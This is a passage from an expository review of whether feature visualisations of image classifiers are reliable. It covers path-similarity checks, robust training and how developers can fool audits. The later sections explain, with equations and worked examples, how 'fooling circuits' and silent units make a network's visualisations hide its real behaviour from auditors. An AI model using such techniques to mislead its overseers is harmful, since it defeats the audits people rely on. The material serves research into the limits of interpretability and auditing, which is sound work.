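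Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL in a three-part study with 58 people. Participants rated how well class pictures fitted a given word, rated how well pictures of hidden units matched photographs that excite those units, and described class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. A text encoder compared each free description with the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence because participants had no label to guide them. The ratings for hidden units favour VITAL because it is designed to imitate photographs of that kind.

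In a second study, 42 people used the pictures to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For nine hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the frequency encoding. For four class outputs, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw only the reference photographs, so we can't tell whether VITAL's pictures helped more than the photographs would have.

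### What the reference photographs contribute

To visualise a class output such as "feather", VITAL takes training photographs labelled "feather" as references and searches for an image that imitates them. The loss doesn't include the "feather" logit or, without relevance weighting, the weights that compute it from the last hidden layer. If someone supplied photographs of donuts instead, VITAL would aim for a donut. With feather photographs, the picture is useful for showing how the network's hidden layers represent feathers, but it can't show that the "feather" output has learned to respond to something else.

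Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by putting 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other classes into the reference set for each ResNet-50 output. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still classified at least 99.8% of the pictures correctly. The references alone caused the change, since the outputs stayed the same. When they chose references without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent.

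For a hidden unit, the references are the patches that activate it most, so they depend partly on the unit. But these patches may also share features that merely accompany the cause of the response, and VITAL can reproduce those too. Relevance weighting reduces this problem to the extent that the relevance scores are right. VITAL's pictures should also do fairly well when researchers compare them with photographs layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues do, but partly because VITAL optimises them for a similar match.

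### Classifiers that need no constraint

A different approach changes the network and leaves the search unconstrained. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on adversarial examples. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst error within a small distance ε of each image:

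min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)]

Here δ is the change to image x, and y is the correct label. Researchers call networks trained in this way robust.

Engstrom and colleagues then maximised the activations of units in the layer before the output, with no penalty, special encoding or random transformations. The robust network produced recognisable patterns. Each unit gave the same kind of pattern whether the search started from noise or from various photographs, and these patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the same search produced images that looked meaningless or barely different from the starting image. A search on an ordinary VGG16 with random shifts and rotations gave better images than the ResNet-50 search, but they were much less clear than the robust network's.

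*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same contrast using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. The result extends to encoders. When *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) searched for images whose embeddings match that of a given image, different random starts led to the same content, sometimes mirrored.

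This makes sense because small contributions add up. Adversarial training penalises the network whenever many invisibly small changes combine to alter its answer. A search on the robust network then has to make larger changes to raise the activation, and these are more likely to be visible shapes and textures. The effect extends well beyond ε, the small distance used in training. Engstrom and colleagues could make an ordinary network represent one photograph almost exactly like another by barely changing the first. With the robust network, they couldn't get close until they allowed changes much larger than ε.

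Fooling images therefore depend on the network as well as on an unconstrained search, because ordinary training leaves units that respond strongly to patterns people can't read.

These results don't settle whether such responses matter for photographs. Adversarial training discourages both quirks and useful patterns that people can't see. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same. Since the search follows those gradients, some of the speckle may be unrelated to how the network classifies photographs.

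A robust network's pictures are also evidence only about that network, not about what an ordinary network with the same architecture has learned. Readable pictures don't mean that a robust network divides the world as people do, given the disagreements Reznik and colleagues found.

### Separating the unit's contribution from the constraint's

The content of a readable picture may come from the constraint, and an unreadable picture may be a product of the search. Feathers in a picture from a generator therefore aren't enough to conclude that the unit responds to feathers, nor is speckle enough to rule it out.

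The way researchers develop these methods makes the problem worse. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems that shares its title with the article by Olah and colleagues, points out that researchers adjust them until the images look intelligible. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for their generator method and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was. When researchers choose a method because its images are readable, that readability is poor evidence that the network is easy to understand.

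A good first check is to make the picture with several values of λ and different kinds of constraint, recording the activation each time. Feathers that appear with total variation, with random shifts and with MACO are more likely to come from the unit than feathers that appear only with a generator. Another check is to keep the constraint and change the network, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their shuffled and recoloured classes. A simple version would use a network with random weights, because any recognisable object in its pictures would have to come from the constraint.

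The starting image also affects the result. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) discusses the related task of finding an image that reproduces a given set of activations. Many images can do so, and which one the search finds depends on the starting image, the penalty and the path of the search. If a unit's pictures differ widely between starting images, any one of them is a poor summary of the unit. Agreement is encouraging, but a strong constraint could also produce it, so it helps to vary both the starting image and the constraint.

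Optimisations from different random starts may all miss the same part of what a unit responds to. To address this, Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. A single image for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested fur texture instead. Photographs that excited the unit supported the new reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, rewarding variety can also introduce errors, such as eyes that have nothing to do with the unit.

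The stopping point is easy to overlook because published pictures rarely show the steps before or after it. Geirhos and colleagues write that there is "no principled way to determine the threshold", meaning the number of steps. For one figure they chose the step counts that looked best, which were 512 for each of three units in an ordinary network and 6, 32 and 6 for three units in a network they had altered. Longer searches on the altered units gave similar but oversaturated pictures, so the choice did little harm there, but in other cases it could change what a viewer sees. Saving the image and its activation at several points, such as after 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps, shows whether a detail like feathers persists as the activation rises or appears only briefly.

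## Checking whether a network processes a visualisation as it does photographs

A detail that appears under several constraints and at several stopping points probably comes from the unit. But the visualisation may still excite the unit through different hidden units than photographs do. To check for this, Geirhos and colleagues proposed comparing the activations that visualisations and photographs cause in each layer of a network. They got the idea from networks they had built to process the two kinds of image by separate routes.

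They reasoned that photographs of the same class share features. If some hidden units respond to paws, for example, most photographs of cats should activate them, and so should a good visualisation of the "cat" output. Photographs of different classes can also share features, such as a blue sky behind both a cat and an aeroplane. The similarity between a visualisation and a photograph is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar photographs are to one another.

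### How the check works

The check uses class outputs, since the labels show which photographs each output should respond to. For every layer, it needs three average similarities:

- r_same, between photographs of the same class
- r_diff, between photographs of different classes
- r_vis, between photographs of a class and visualisations of that class's output

Geirhos and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. For each of two images, we list all the activations in the layer and replace each one with its rank in the list. If no two activations in a list are equal, the correlation is

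ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations and D is the difference between the two ranks of one activation. The result is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and close to 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other.

The last step rescales r_vis so that photographs of different classes score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1:

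path similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Suppose that in some layer r_same is 0.40, r_diff is 0.20 and r_vis is 0.22. The path similarity is then 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1, so the visualisation is only slightly more like photographs of its class than an unrelated photograph would be. In a layer with the same r_diff and r_vis but an r_same of 0.25, the path similarity would be 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4.

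Rescaling makes layers comparable, but it also magnifies noise in layers where r_same and r_diff are close. If they are 0.21 and 0.20, an error of 0.005 in r_vis changes the path similarity by 0.5. This probably affects early layers most, since edges and colours differ little from class to class. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two values differed by less than 0.01.

### The result for Inception-V1

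Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the ImageNet validation photographs of different classes in every layer would take about 1,800 years. So they picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 visualisations for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified, because the class output doesn't respond to those as it should.

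Even with 10 classes, they computed only every tenth comparison between photographs of the same class, every hundredth between photographs of different classes, and every fifth between a photograph and a visualisation. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so r_vis is based on at most 100 comparisons per class in each layer.

The path similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

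The rise near the end is only weak evidence that the network processes the visualisations as it does photographs. Any image with a high logit for a class must strongly activate units in the last hidden layer that have positive weights for that class, as photographs of the class do. This would be true even of a fooling image made of dots, so the middle layers are a better test.

The published curve is smoother than the data because each point averages seven neighbouring layers. The shaded band around it shows how much the values vary between layers, not between classes, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it doesn't measure statistical significance. The test covered 10 classes, one network and one visualisation method. Its result is a clear warning about a widely used combination of network and method, but we can't assume that it holds for others. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks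 might give different results.

### Other measures and unfamiliar photographs

Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced rank correlation with cosine similarity or with Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Cosine similarity is quick enough to compute that they could include every comparison for the chosen classes, so skipping comparisons doesn't explain the result.

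None of the three measures changes if every activation for one image becomes ten times as large. Visualisations usually cause larger activations than photographs, but this difference in overall strength therefore can't be the cause of the low similarity. The check would also count a visualisation as identical to a photograph if the two activated the same units in the same proportions and differed only in strength.

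A reviewer asked whether visualisations fail only because they are unlike the images the network was trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff using two other sets of photographs, and kept the old r_vis. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are roughly 10–15% less accurate. NINCO has photographs of things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. If unfamiliar images generally produced low similarities, r_same should have dropped much closer to r_vis with these sets.

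That did not happen. Unfamiliar photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than ImageNet photographs were to visualisations, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues infer that unfamiliarity either plays no role or is much greater for visualisations than for NINCO photographs.

The second possibility is serious, and this control can't rule it out. The control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas r_vis compares an unfamiliar picture with a familiar photograph. Two NINCO photographs of the same thing could be unusual in the same way and so cause similar activations.

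A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats, using only drawings that the network classifies correctly. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, then low path similarity would be normal for pictures that aren't photographs, and it would be little evidence about visualisations in particular. If the drawings scored much higher, the case against visualisations would be stronger.

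### What similarity to an unrelated photograph means

A path similarity of 0 means that the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as unrelated photographs are. It doesn't show that the visualisation has nothing of its class in it, because unrelated photographs can also be similar to photographs of the class. Photographs tend to have natural lighting, for instance, and a main subject near the middle.

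Suppose for simplicity that similarities from different sources add together. In the example above, any two photographs might have a similarity of 0.20 because both are photographs, and two photographs of the same class another 0.20 because they share that class. A visualisation's 0.22 could then consist of 0.20 for looking like a photograph and 0.02 for its class, or of 0.02 for looking like a photograph and 0.20 for its class. The path similarity is 0.1 in both cases, even though in the second the visualisation would activate the features of its class as well as a photograph does.

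Comparing photographs of cats with visualisations of "donut" would separate the two cases. The similarity would be about 0.20 in the first case, almost the same as for visualisations of "cat", and about 0.02 in the second. Geirhos and colleagues don't include this comparison in their procedure, but it would be worth adding because it needs only the images they already had.

Some of the low similarity could also reflect where features appear in an image rather than which features appear. Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels with a map of 112 × 112 positions each. The correlation treats every position separately, so two images that activate the same channel in different places can look dissimilar. Görgün and colleagues observe that many visualisation methods repeat the same pattern across the image, while a photograph often has a single object in one place.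 Averaging each channel over its map before computing the correlation would show how much of the result depends on position.

### Similar activations and shared causes

Geirhos and colleagues say their result shows that photographs and visualisations take different "paths" through the network. They define a path as part of the network's graph that starts at units in the first layer and ends at the unit under study. In practice, they represent an image's path by all the activations the image causes, whether or not those activations affect the unit.

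*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) defines a unit's circuit as a pruned version of the network that keeps only the most important filters and still approximates the unit's output. This is narrower than the image's path in the check, which would include another unit that responds strongly to the image even if it has no effect on that output.

An example with five hidden units shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that only the first unit affects the "feather" logit. A photograph of a feather gives the five units activations of 9, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a visualisation gives them 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 20 and

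ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0

The correlation is zero, although the same unit, at the same activation, produces the logit for both images. Conversely, in a layer with thousands of units, two images may have almost perfectly correlated activations but differ in the few units that determine the score.

Geirhos and colleagues caution that the higher correlations in late layers don't prove that the activations arise in the same way. Similarly, the low correlations in earlier layers show that a visualisation's activations there are not typical of its class, but they don't show that the visualisation lacks the features that give photographs their score.

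The check would come closer to measuring causes if it weighted each activation by its relevance to the class output, as Görgün and colleagues do when they make pictures. A more direct test would be to find the hidden units whose removal most reduces the "feather" logit for photographs, remove them, and measure how much the logit falls for the visualisation. If it fell about as much, the logit would depend on the same units for both images, whatever their overall correlation. If it hardly changed, that would be much stronger evidence of a separate route than a low correlation is.

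### Differences in early layers

A drawing and a photograph of a cat have different edges and textures, but both might activate units that respond to ears. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may likewise differ from photographs in low-level features. Their argument concerns the middle and later layers, which Olah and colleagues described as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. In those layers, a visualisation that explains how the network recognises cats should produce activations similar to those produced by photographs of cats.

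This is a reasonable expectation, but the descriptions of the layers come largely from feature visualisations. If these are a poor guide to how units respond to photographs, we can't be sure that the middle layers respond to object parts. Evidence from photographs about which layers distinguish parts such as ears and wheels would strengthen the argument.

### Misleading pictures that would pass

High path similarity throughout the network wouldn't prove that a picture shows what the output responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The "cow" output might respond only to the grass. A visualisation that showed a realistic cow on grass would cause much the same activations as the training photographs and so pass the check, but a viewer would naturally conclude that the output detects cows.

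Photographs that strongly activate a unit would also pass this check, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, because the network processes them as it does any other photograph. A photograph of a cow on grass would pass but, like the visualisation, wouldn't reveal the mistake. To discover it, a researcher would need photographs of empty fields and of cows elsewhere, such as on a beach.

They therefore present the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation method. They compare it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. Even "necessary" may be too strong for the present version, given the problems with position and with unrelated photographs, since a picture could contain the right features and still score badly.

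Hidden units are also difficult because they have no labels to define r_same. A researcher could instead use the photographs that activate the unit most. But for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, those photographs would differ a good deal, and an accurate picture of a cat's face would resemble only some of them. The researcher would first have to sort the photographs into groups.

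### Later uses of the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the check on it. Few seem to have done so. The clearest example is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Here x₀ is the original photograph, h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a chosen hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search exaggerates whatever in the photograph excites the unit while keeping the activations in that layer close to those produced by the original.

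The experiment used Inception-V1 and 50 random ImageNet classes. It took all 1,751 validation photographs of those classes that the network classified correctly and altered each one to raise the logit of its correct class, using five values of λ from 0 to 10. The measure was Pearson correlation. The averages excluded the correlation between each altered image and its own original, which would have been trivially high.

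Ordinary feature visualisations again did poorly. The altered photographs were, on average, more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another. *Feature Accentuation* calls such images "super-natural". It plots the similarities as curves without a table of values, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

An image can score higher than real photographs if its activations contain only what the photographs' activations have in common. Suppose that the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an unrelated individual part, and that both parts vary equally. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image with only the common part has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each photograph. Strengthening what the photographs have in common could therefore push an image past r_same without making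 it a better explanation, so r_same isn't the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues took it to be.

The method also has an advantage in this comparison. It starts from a photograph, which if unaltered would match the photographs' own average, and its penalty explicitly favours activations like those of a photograph. But starting from a photograph was not enough, because with λ at 0 the images drifted towards something like ordinary visualisations and their similarity to photographs fell. With a very strong penalty, similarity was excellent in early layers but worse in later ones, so an intermediate value did best. The choice of layer for the penalty made only a small difference, though the earliest and latest layers tested did slightly worse.

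These results show that a visualisation can have high path similarity without a second network to generate it, but not that viewers will interpret the picture correctly. *Feature Accentuation* describes a photograph of an iguana altered to raise the "school bus" logit. The picture changes substantially, so a viewer might think the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph, when that logit was among the lowest. To prevent this mistake, the method adds a mask that hides regions with little influence on the chosen output.

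Researchers have mostly tested newer methods in other ways. Görgün and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's activations for their VITAL pictures of five dog breeds with its activations for photographs. The VITAL pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, whereas pictures made with the frequency encoding of Olah and colleagues collapsed to a single point far from any photograph. DeepInversion's pictures also fell among the photographs of the right breed, although it was hard to see a dog in them. A picture can therefore match photographs in the last hidden layer without being recognisable.

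They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features in two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For the transformer ViT-L/16, VITAL's distance from photographs was 126, compared with 947 for MACO. For ResNet-50, the distances were 59 and 361. These differences are large, but they too concern features late in the network, where even ordinary visualisations of Inception-V1 become more like photographs.

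VITAL matches activations in several layers but ignores where in a map each activation occurs, so its pictures wouldn't necessarily do well in a full check. For example, by VITAL's measure, the values 2, 0, 6 and 1 match 0, 1, 2 and 6 perfectly, but the rank correlation between the two sequences is zero.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, steer an image generator towards pictures that activate features inside DINOv3. They regard a picture as faithful to the model if it strongly activates the chosen feature, so they adjusted the methods they compared to reach similar activations. Across 100 features, the average activation was 16.2 for their method and 16.5 for MACO. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of pictures showed a common idea. The average rating was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO.

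The ratings show that the new pictures are easier to interpret. Equal activations don't show that they are faithful in the relevant sense, since fooling images also produce high scores. Because the generator draws pictures that look like photographs, they might well pass the check but could still include the equivalent of a cow beside the grass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may add plausible content and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

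No published study appears to have run the layer-by-layer check on a vision transformer. The procedure needs only a list of activations from each layer, so it would work on one with little change. ViT-B/16 would be a good place to start, because simple searches fool it easily and its activations for fooling images, visualisations and photographs could be compared together.

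## Networks built so that visualisation and behaviour disagree

In an ordinary network, low path similarity only suggests that a visualisation and a photograph activate an output through different routes. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the routes are certain to differ, because they designed both. In these networks, a class output might respond to photographs of feathers while its visualisation shows a donut.

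### One output with two responses

The main construction is a fooling circuit. The images produced during a visualisation search look very different from photographs, so the circuit can use a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier outputs z = 1 for a photograph and z = 0 for an image from a search.

The circuit connects the detector to two units. One is the original "feather" unit, with activation y. The other, with activation x, is a unit whose visualisation the designer wants people to see, such as "donut". Two gates each let one of these activations through and block the other:

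B = max(0, x − kz)

C = max(0, y + kz − k)

Here k is a constant at least as large as both x and y. The new "feather" output is A = B + C.

Suppose that k = 10 and an image gives the donut unit an activation of 6 and the feather unit an activation of 2. If the image comes from a visualisation search, z = 0 and

B = max(0, 6 − 0) = 6, C = max(0, 2 + 0 − 10) = 0, so A = 6

If it is a photograph, z = 1 and

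B = max(0, 6 − 10) = 0, C = max(0, 2 + 10 − 10) = 2, so A = 2

The output therefore copies the donut unit on visualisations and the feather unit on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for all non-negative x and y up to k. A smaller constant wouldn't block the unwanted activation completely. With k = 5, the output for the photograph would be 1 + 2 = 3, because some of the donut unit's activation would leak through.

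A search for an image that raises the new "feather" output starts from noise. The detector outputs 0 on noise, so the "feather" output equals the donut unit's activation, and following the gradient changes the image to excite the donut unit more. The search therefore ends with the same picture as a search on the donut unit itself.

A second lemma covers any search algorithm whose images never coincide with photographs. If both units have bounded activations, some network matches the donut unit on the search images and the feather unit on photographs. The lemma has a small gap, because it applies to a search that raises the donut unit's activation, whereas a user would raise the new output's activation. With gradient ascent, the two searches take the same steps if the detector also outputs 0 for all images very close to the ones they pass through. The lemma doesn't guarantee this, but the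 experiments show that the circuit works in practice.

### The altered Inception-V1

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues added a fooling circuit to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, so that visualising each class output produced the image for the class 100 places away in the list. In another, they made the visualisations of outputs show the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* or a photograph of puppies. The pictures were somewhat distorted but easy to recognise.

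The circuit lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs from 69.146% to 68.744%, a net loss of 201 correct answers out of 50,000. The right class was among the network's top five choices for 88.330% of the photographs, down from 88.858%. The conference poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describes behaviour on natural input as "identical", which is slightly too strong for this network.

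The small loss comes from photographs that the detector mistakes for visualisations. On images it had not seen in training, the detector was right 99.66% of the time for photographs and 99.31% for images from searches, or 99.49% overall. Geirhos and colleagues also give 99.49% as the share of validation photographs for which the altered and original networks made the same prediction. These are different quantities, so one description is probably wrong.

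They then tested the altered network on less familiar photographs. It made the same prediction as the original for 9,952 of 10,000 photographs in ImageNet-V2 and for 5,797 of 5,878 in NINCO, whose photographs show none of the ImageNet classes. The share of changed predictions was nearly three times as high on NINCO (1.38% compared with 0.48%). Drawings or computer graphics might well trigger the circuit more often still, since they are even less like the photographs the detector learned from.

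The detector recognised visualisations just as accurately when Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling, even though this changed the pictures substantially. This doesn't show that it would recognise pictures produced by a generator, or pictures that start from a photograph and stay close to it. A designer who expected such pictures could train the detector on them, but those that look more like photographs should be harder to distinguish from photographs.

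### Silent units

Geirhos and colleagues' second method produces misleading visualisations without a detector. It adds silent units, which have zero activation for every image in the ImageNet training set. These units stay inactive on photographs but become active at the much higher activations that a visualisation search reaches, where they determine what the picture looks like.

They applied this to a layer of ResNet-50 with 512 units. All 512 visualisations became nearly identical, although the units still responded differently to photographs. The network's accuracy on the validation photographs did not change, and its predictions matched the original network's for every photograph in ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. The method also worked on an earlier layer, on more than one layer at once, and when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

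Ordinary networks contain silent units too. In the first version of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues counted silent neurons in several networks trained on ImageNet. Silent neurons made up 4.36% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 2.28% in ResNet-50, but Inception-V1 had only 11. ResNet-50 also had 156 silent channels (0.69% of the total), and visualisations of a random sample of these looked much like those of other channels.

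These units are unlikely to be arranged in the misleading way that Geirhos and colleagues designed. But they show that a unit can have a detailed visualisation even if it plays no part in classifying the training photographs. Activation maximisation searches for an image that strongly activates a unit, regardless of how the rest of the network uses that activation.

### Robust networks

Engstrom and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples makes visualisations more readable, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it also makes them harder to manipulate. They again made the visualisations in one layer nearly identical, this time in a robust ResNet-50, and accuracy fell only from 63.924% to 63.784%.

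The manipulation had a small drawback this time because visualisations and photographs caused more similar activations in the robust network. For some units, certain photographs even caused slightly higher activations than the visualisation. This made it harder to change what happens at high activations without affecting any photographs. The result suggests that robust training offers some protection, but far too little to prevent the manipulation.

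Only the fooling circuit's detector was tested on the robust network. Although it was trained on Inception-V1's visualisations, it could tell the robust network's visualisations from photographs with 99.19% accuracy. A complete circuit would very probably work too, but the paper doesn't report building one.

### Two meanings of "unreliable"

The paper's definition of unreliability has a mismatch between its words and its formula. In words, visualisations are unreliable if a unit's picture can change while its behaviour stays the same. The formula describes the opposite case, in which two units have the same picture but behave differently. If Φ(f) is the visualisation of a unit f, and g is another unit, we can write the two conditions as

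- changed picture: f = g on photographs, but Φ(f) ≠ Φ(g)
- shared picture: Φ(f) = Φ(g), but f ≠ g on photographs

Neither condition implies the other. A name would still identify a person who had several, provided nobody else shared it, but a name shared by many people would not, even if each of them had only one. Someone who uses a visualisation to learn how a unit behaves is likewise working from the name to the person, so the shared-picture condition is the one that matters to them. The changed-picture condition matters to a supplier who wants to hide something without making the network perform worse.

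The experiments meet both conditions, depending on which units we compare, whereas the general theorems about maxima concern only shared pictures.

| Evidence | Changed picture, same behaviour | Same picture, different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | New "feather" output and original "feather" unit | New "feather" output and "donut" unit |
| Silent units | Each altered unit and its original version | The 512 altered units compared with one another |
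| Theorems about maxima | Not addressed | Two functions with the same maximum and minimum |

Taken literally, both conditions also cover harmless cases. Two searches on a dog unit might produce a dog's face and a dog's body, so the picture would change although both pictures were accurate. Or suppose unit f has activations between 0 and 1, and unit g's activation is the square of f's. The two units have the same best image and rank all photographs in the same order, but an image that gives 0.5 for f gives 0.25 for g. They would count as behaving differently, although the same picture would describe both equally well.

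The experiments are convincing because they go well beyond such cases. Someone who relied on the visualisation of the altered "feather" output would expect that output to respond to donuts, and would be wrong about almost every photograph of a feather or a donut.

### Objections and replies

Adding a fooling circuit requires access to the network. This is reassuring for researchers who trained a network themselves, but not for people who received a network from somebody else, since the supplier could have added such a circuit.

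The added parts might also be easy to find. A standard Inception-V1 has no separate classifier that runs from the input image to the last layer, so comparing the network with the published design would reveal the circuit. The original "feather" unit inside the circuit also keeps its visualisation. An auditor who visualised both that unit and the final output would see feathers for the first and a donut for the second, and would have reason to investigate.

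Geirhos and colleagues accept that a known manipulation is easy to detect, and that a visualisation method which stops below the maximum might get around the silent units. But they argue that there are many other ways to mislead, and expect each defence to prompt a new manipulation, as has happened with adversarial examples. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this prediction in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They altered visualisations by further training, without changing the network's architecture, and also proposed a defence. Checking a network for added parts is therefore worthwhile, but would miss manipulations of this kind.

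Another objection is that most developers don't want to deceive anyone. Geirhos and colleagues agree, but argue that an interpretability method should be reliable even when developers are dishonest. They add that their theorems and their layer-by-layer comparison of unaltered networks don't depend on bad intent. This reply is strong for audits, which exist partly because outsiders can't take a developer's word. It is weaker for everyday research, where the altered networks show that visualisation and behaviour can disagree but give little reason to expect that they will.

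A supplier might also have a motive to build such a network. If a network predicts better by using something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender, the supplier might prefer to change what auditors see rather than remove the bias and risk losing accuracy.

### What an outside auditor can conclude

Any auditor would be suspicious if the visualisation of a "feather" output showed a donut, so a dishonest supplier would choose a more plausible image. For example, a network's "doctor" output might rely heavily on whether the person in a photograph is a man, while its visualisation shows stethoscopes and white coats. An auditor who trusted the visualisation would conclude that the output detects medical equipment and clothing.

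Tests with photographs would still reveal the bias, because the manipulation leaves the network's responses to photographs almost unchanged. The auditor could compare the "doctor" logit for photographs of men and women in the same clothes and setting. Looking only at the photographs that activate a unit most is less reliable. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues that changed which photographs these were without changing the visualisation.

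The layer-by-layer comparison with photographs might also detect some fooling circuits. If the altered "feather" output visualises as a donut, the visualisation should activate the last hidden layer much as photographs of donuts do. Its similarity to photographs of feathers should therefore stay low even in late layers, where ordinary visualisations become more like photographs of their class. Geirhos and colleagues don't report this test. It would be less useful for the "doctor" output, because a picture of a stethoscope could resemble many photographs of doctors.

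Geirhos and colleagues conclude that, "contrary to calls in the literature", visualisations are not a reliable tool for auditing a network that someone else trained. The conclusion is sound, but the calls were more cautious than that phrase suggests. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues wrote only that it "might be a fruitful direction" to include activation maximisation in tests of AI applications. The other work Geirhos and colleagues cite for these calls, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), describes interpretability in general as likely to become a key part of audits in sensitive areas. It lists feature visualisation as one of many methods and warns that misleading explanations could produce "unjustified trust".

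How much this matters depends on what an auditor already assumes about the company being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. At the lower two levels, auditors can't rule out deliberate concealment, and the second explicitly assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The third level is the first to include full access to the models' internals, thorough interpretability research and cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models, and the paper describes this level as not yet feasible.

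Under this scheme, an auditor would be guaranteed the weights needed for gradient ascent only at a level where the audit is also meant to catch most concealment. Visualisations would then have to be reliable even if the supplier were dishonest, and the altered networks show that they are not.

Verifying that a supplier computed the picture correctly wouldn't solve the problem. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic method for proving that an explanation came from a particular confidential model. The method can't help if someone has trained that model to produce innocent explanations for biased predictions. Ruling that out would require a proof of how the model was trained. The same limit applies to a fooling circuit, because the donut is the correct result of running the search on the altered network.

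Auditors still have good reasons to ask for access to a network's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 small classifiers, in which small networks were trained to tell whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to internal activations was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, the number of queries and computing power mattered more. The result about activations doesn't transfer directly to fooling circuits, because the classifiers were unaltered and only the reports were false. An altered network gives its real response to every query, so an auditor would have to look for the separate routes inside it.

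Explanations of single predictions face a similar limit. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that current methods of this kind give no definite information unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. An auditor would then need a way to check that assertion.

The poster by Geirhos and colleagues recommends using feature visualisations to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them. An auditor who sees stethoscopes in the visualisation of a "doctor" output could use the picture to decide which photographs to test next, but shouldn't count it as evidence that the output is free of bias.

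## What a function's maximum can tell you about the function

The altered networks show that a visualisation can mislead, but they give little indication of when a user could rely on one. Geirhos and colleagues also studied that question mathematically, treating a unit as a function and asking how well a user who knows which image maximises it can predict its value for other images. They proved that in the worst case knowing this image doesn't help at all, even if the user knows a good deal about the kind of function involved.

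### The prediction problem

Let f be the function that a unit computes. Its input x is a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and its output is also between 0 and 1, like a class confidence or a rescaled activation. The user receives

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which gives the image where f is lowest, the image where it is highest, and the values of f at both. This is more than real users get. Their search may stop at a local maximum, and they often don't look for a minimum.

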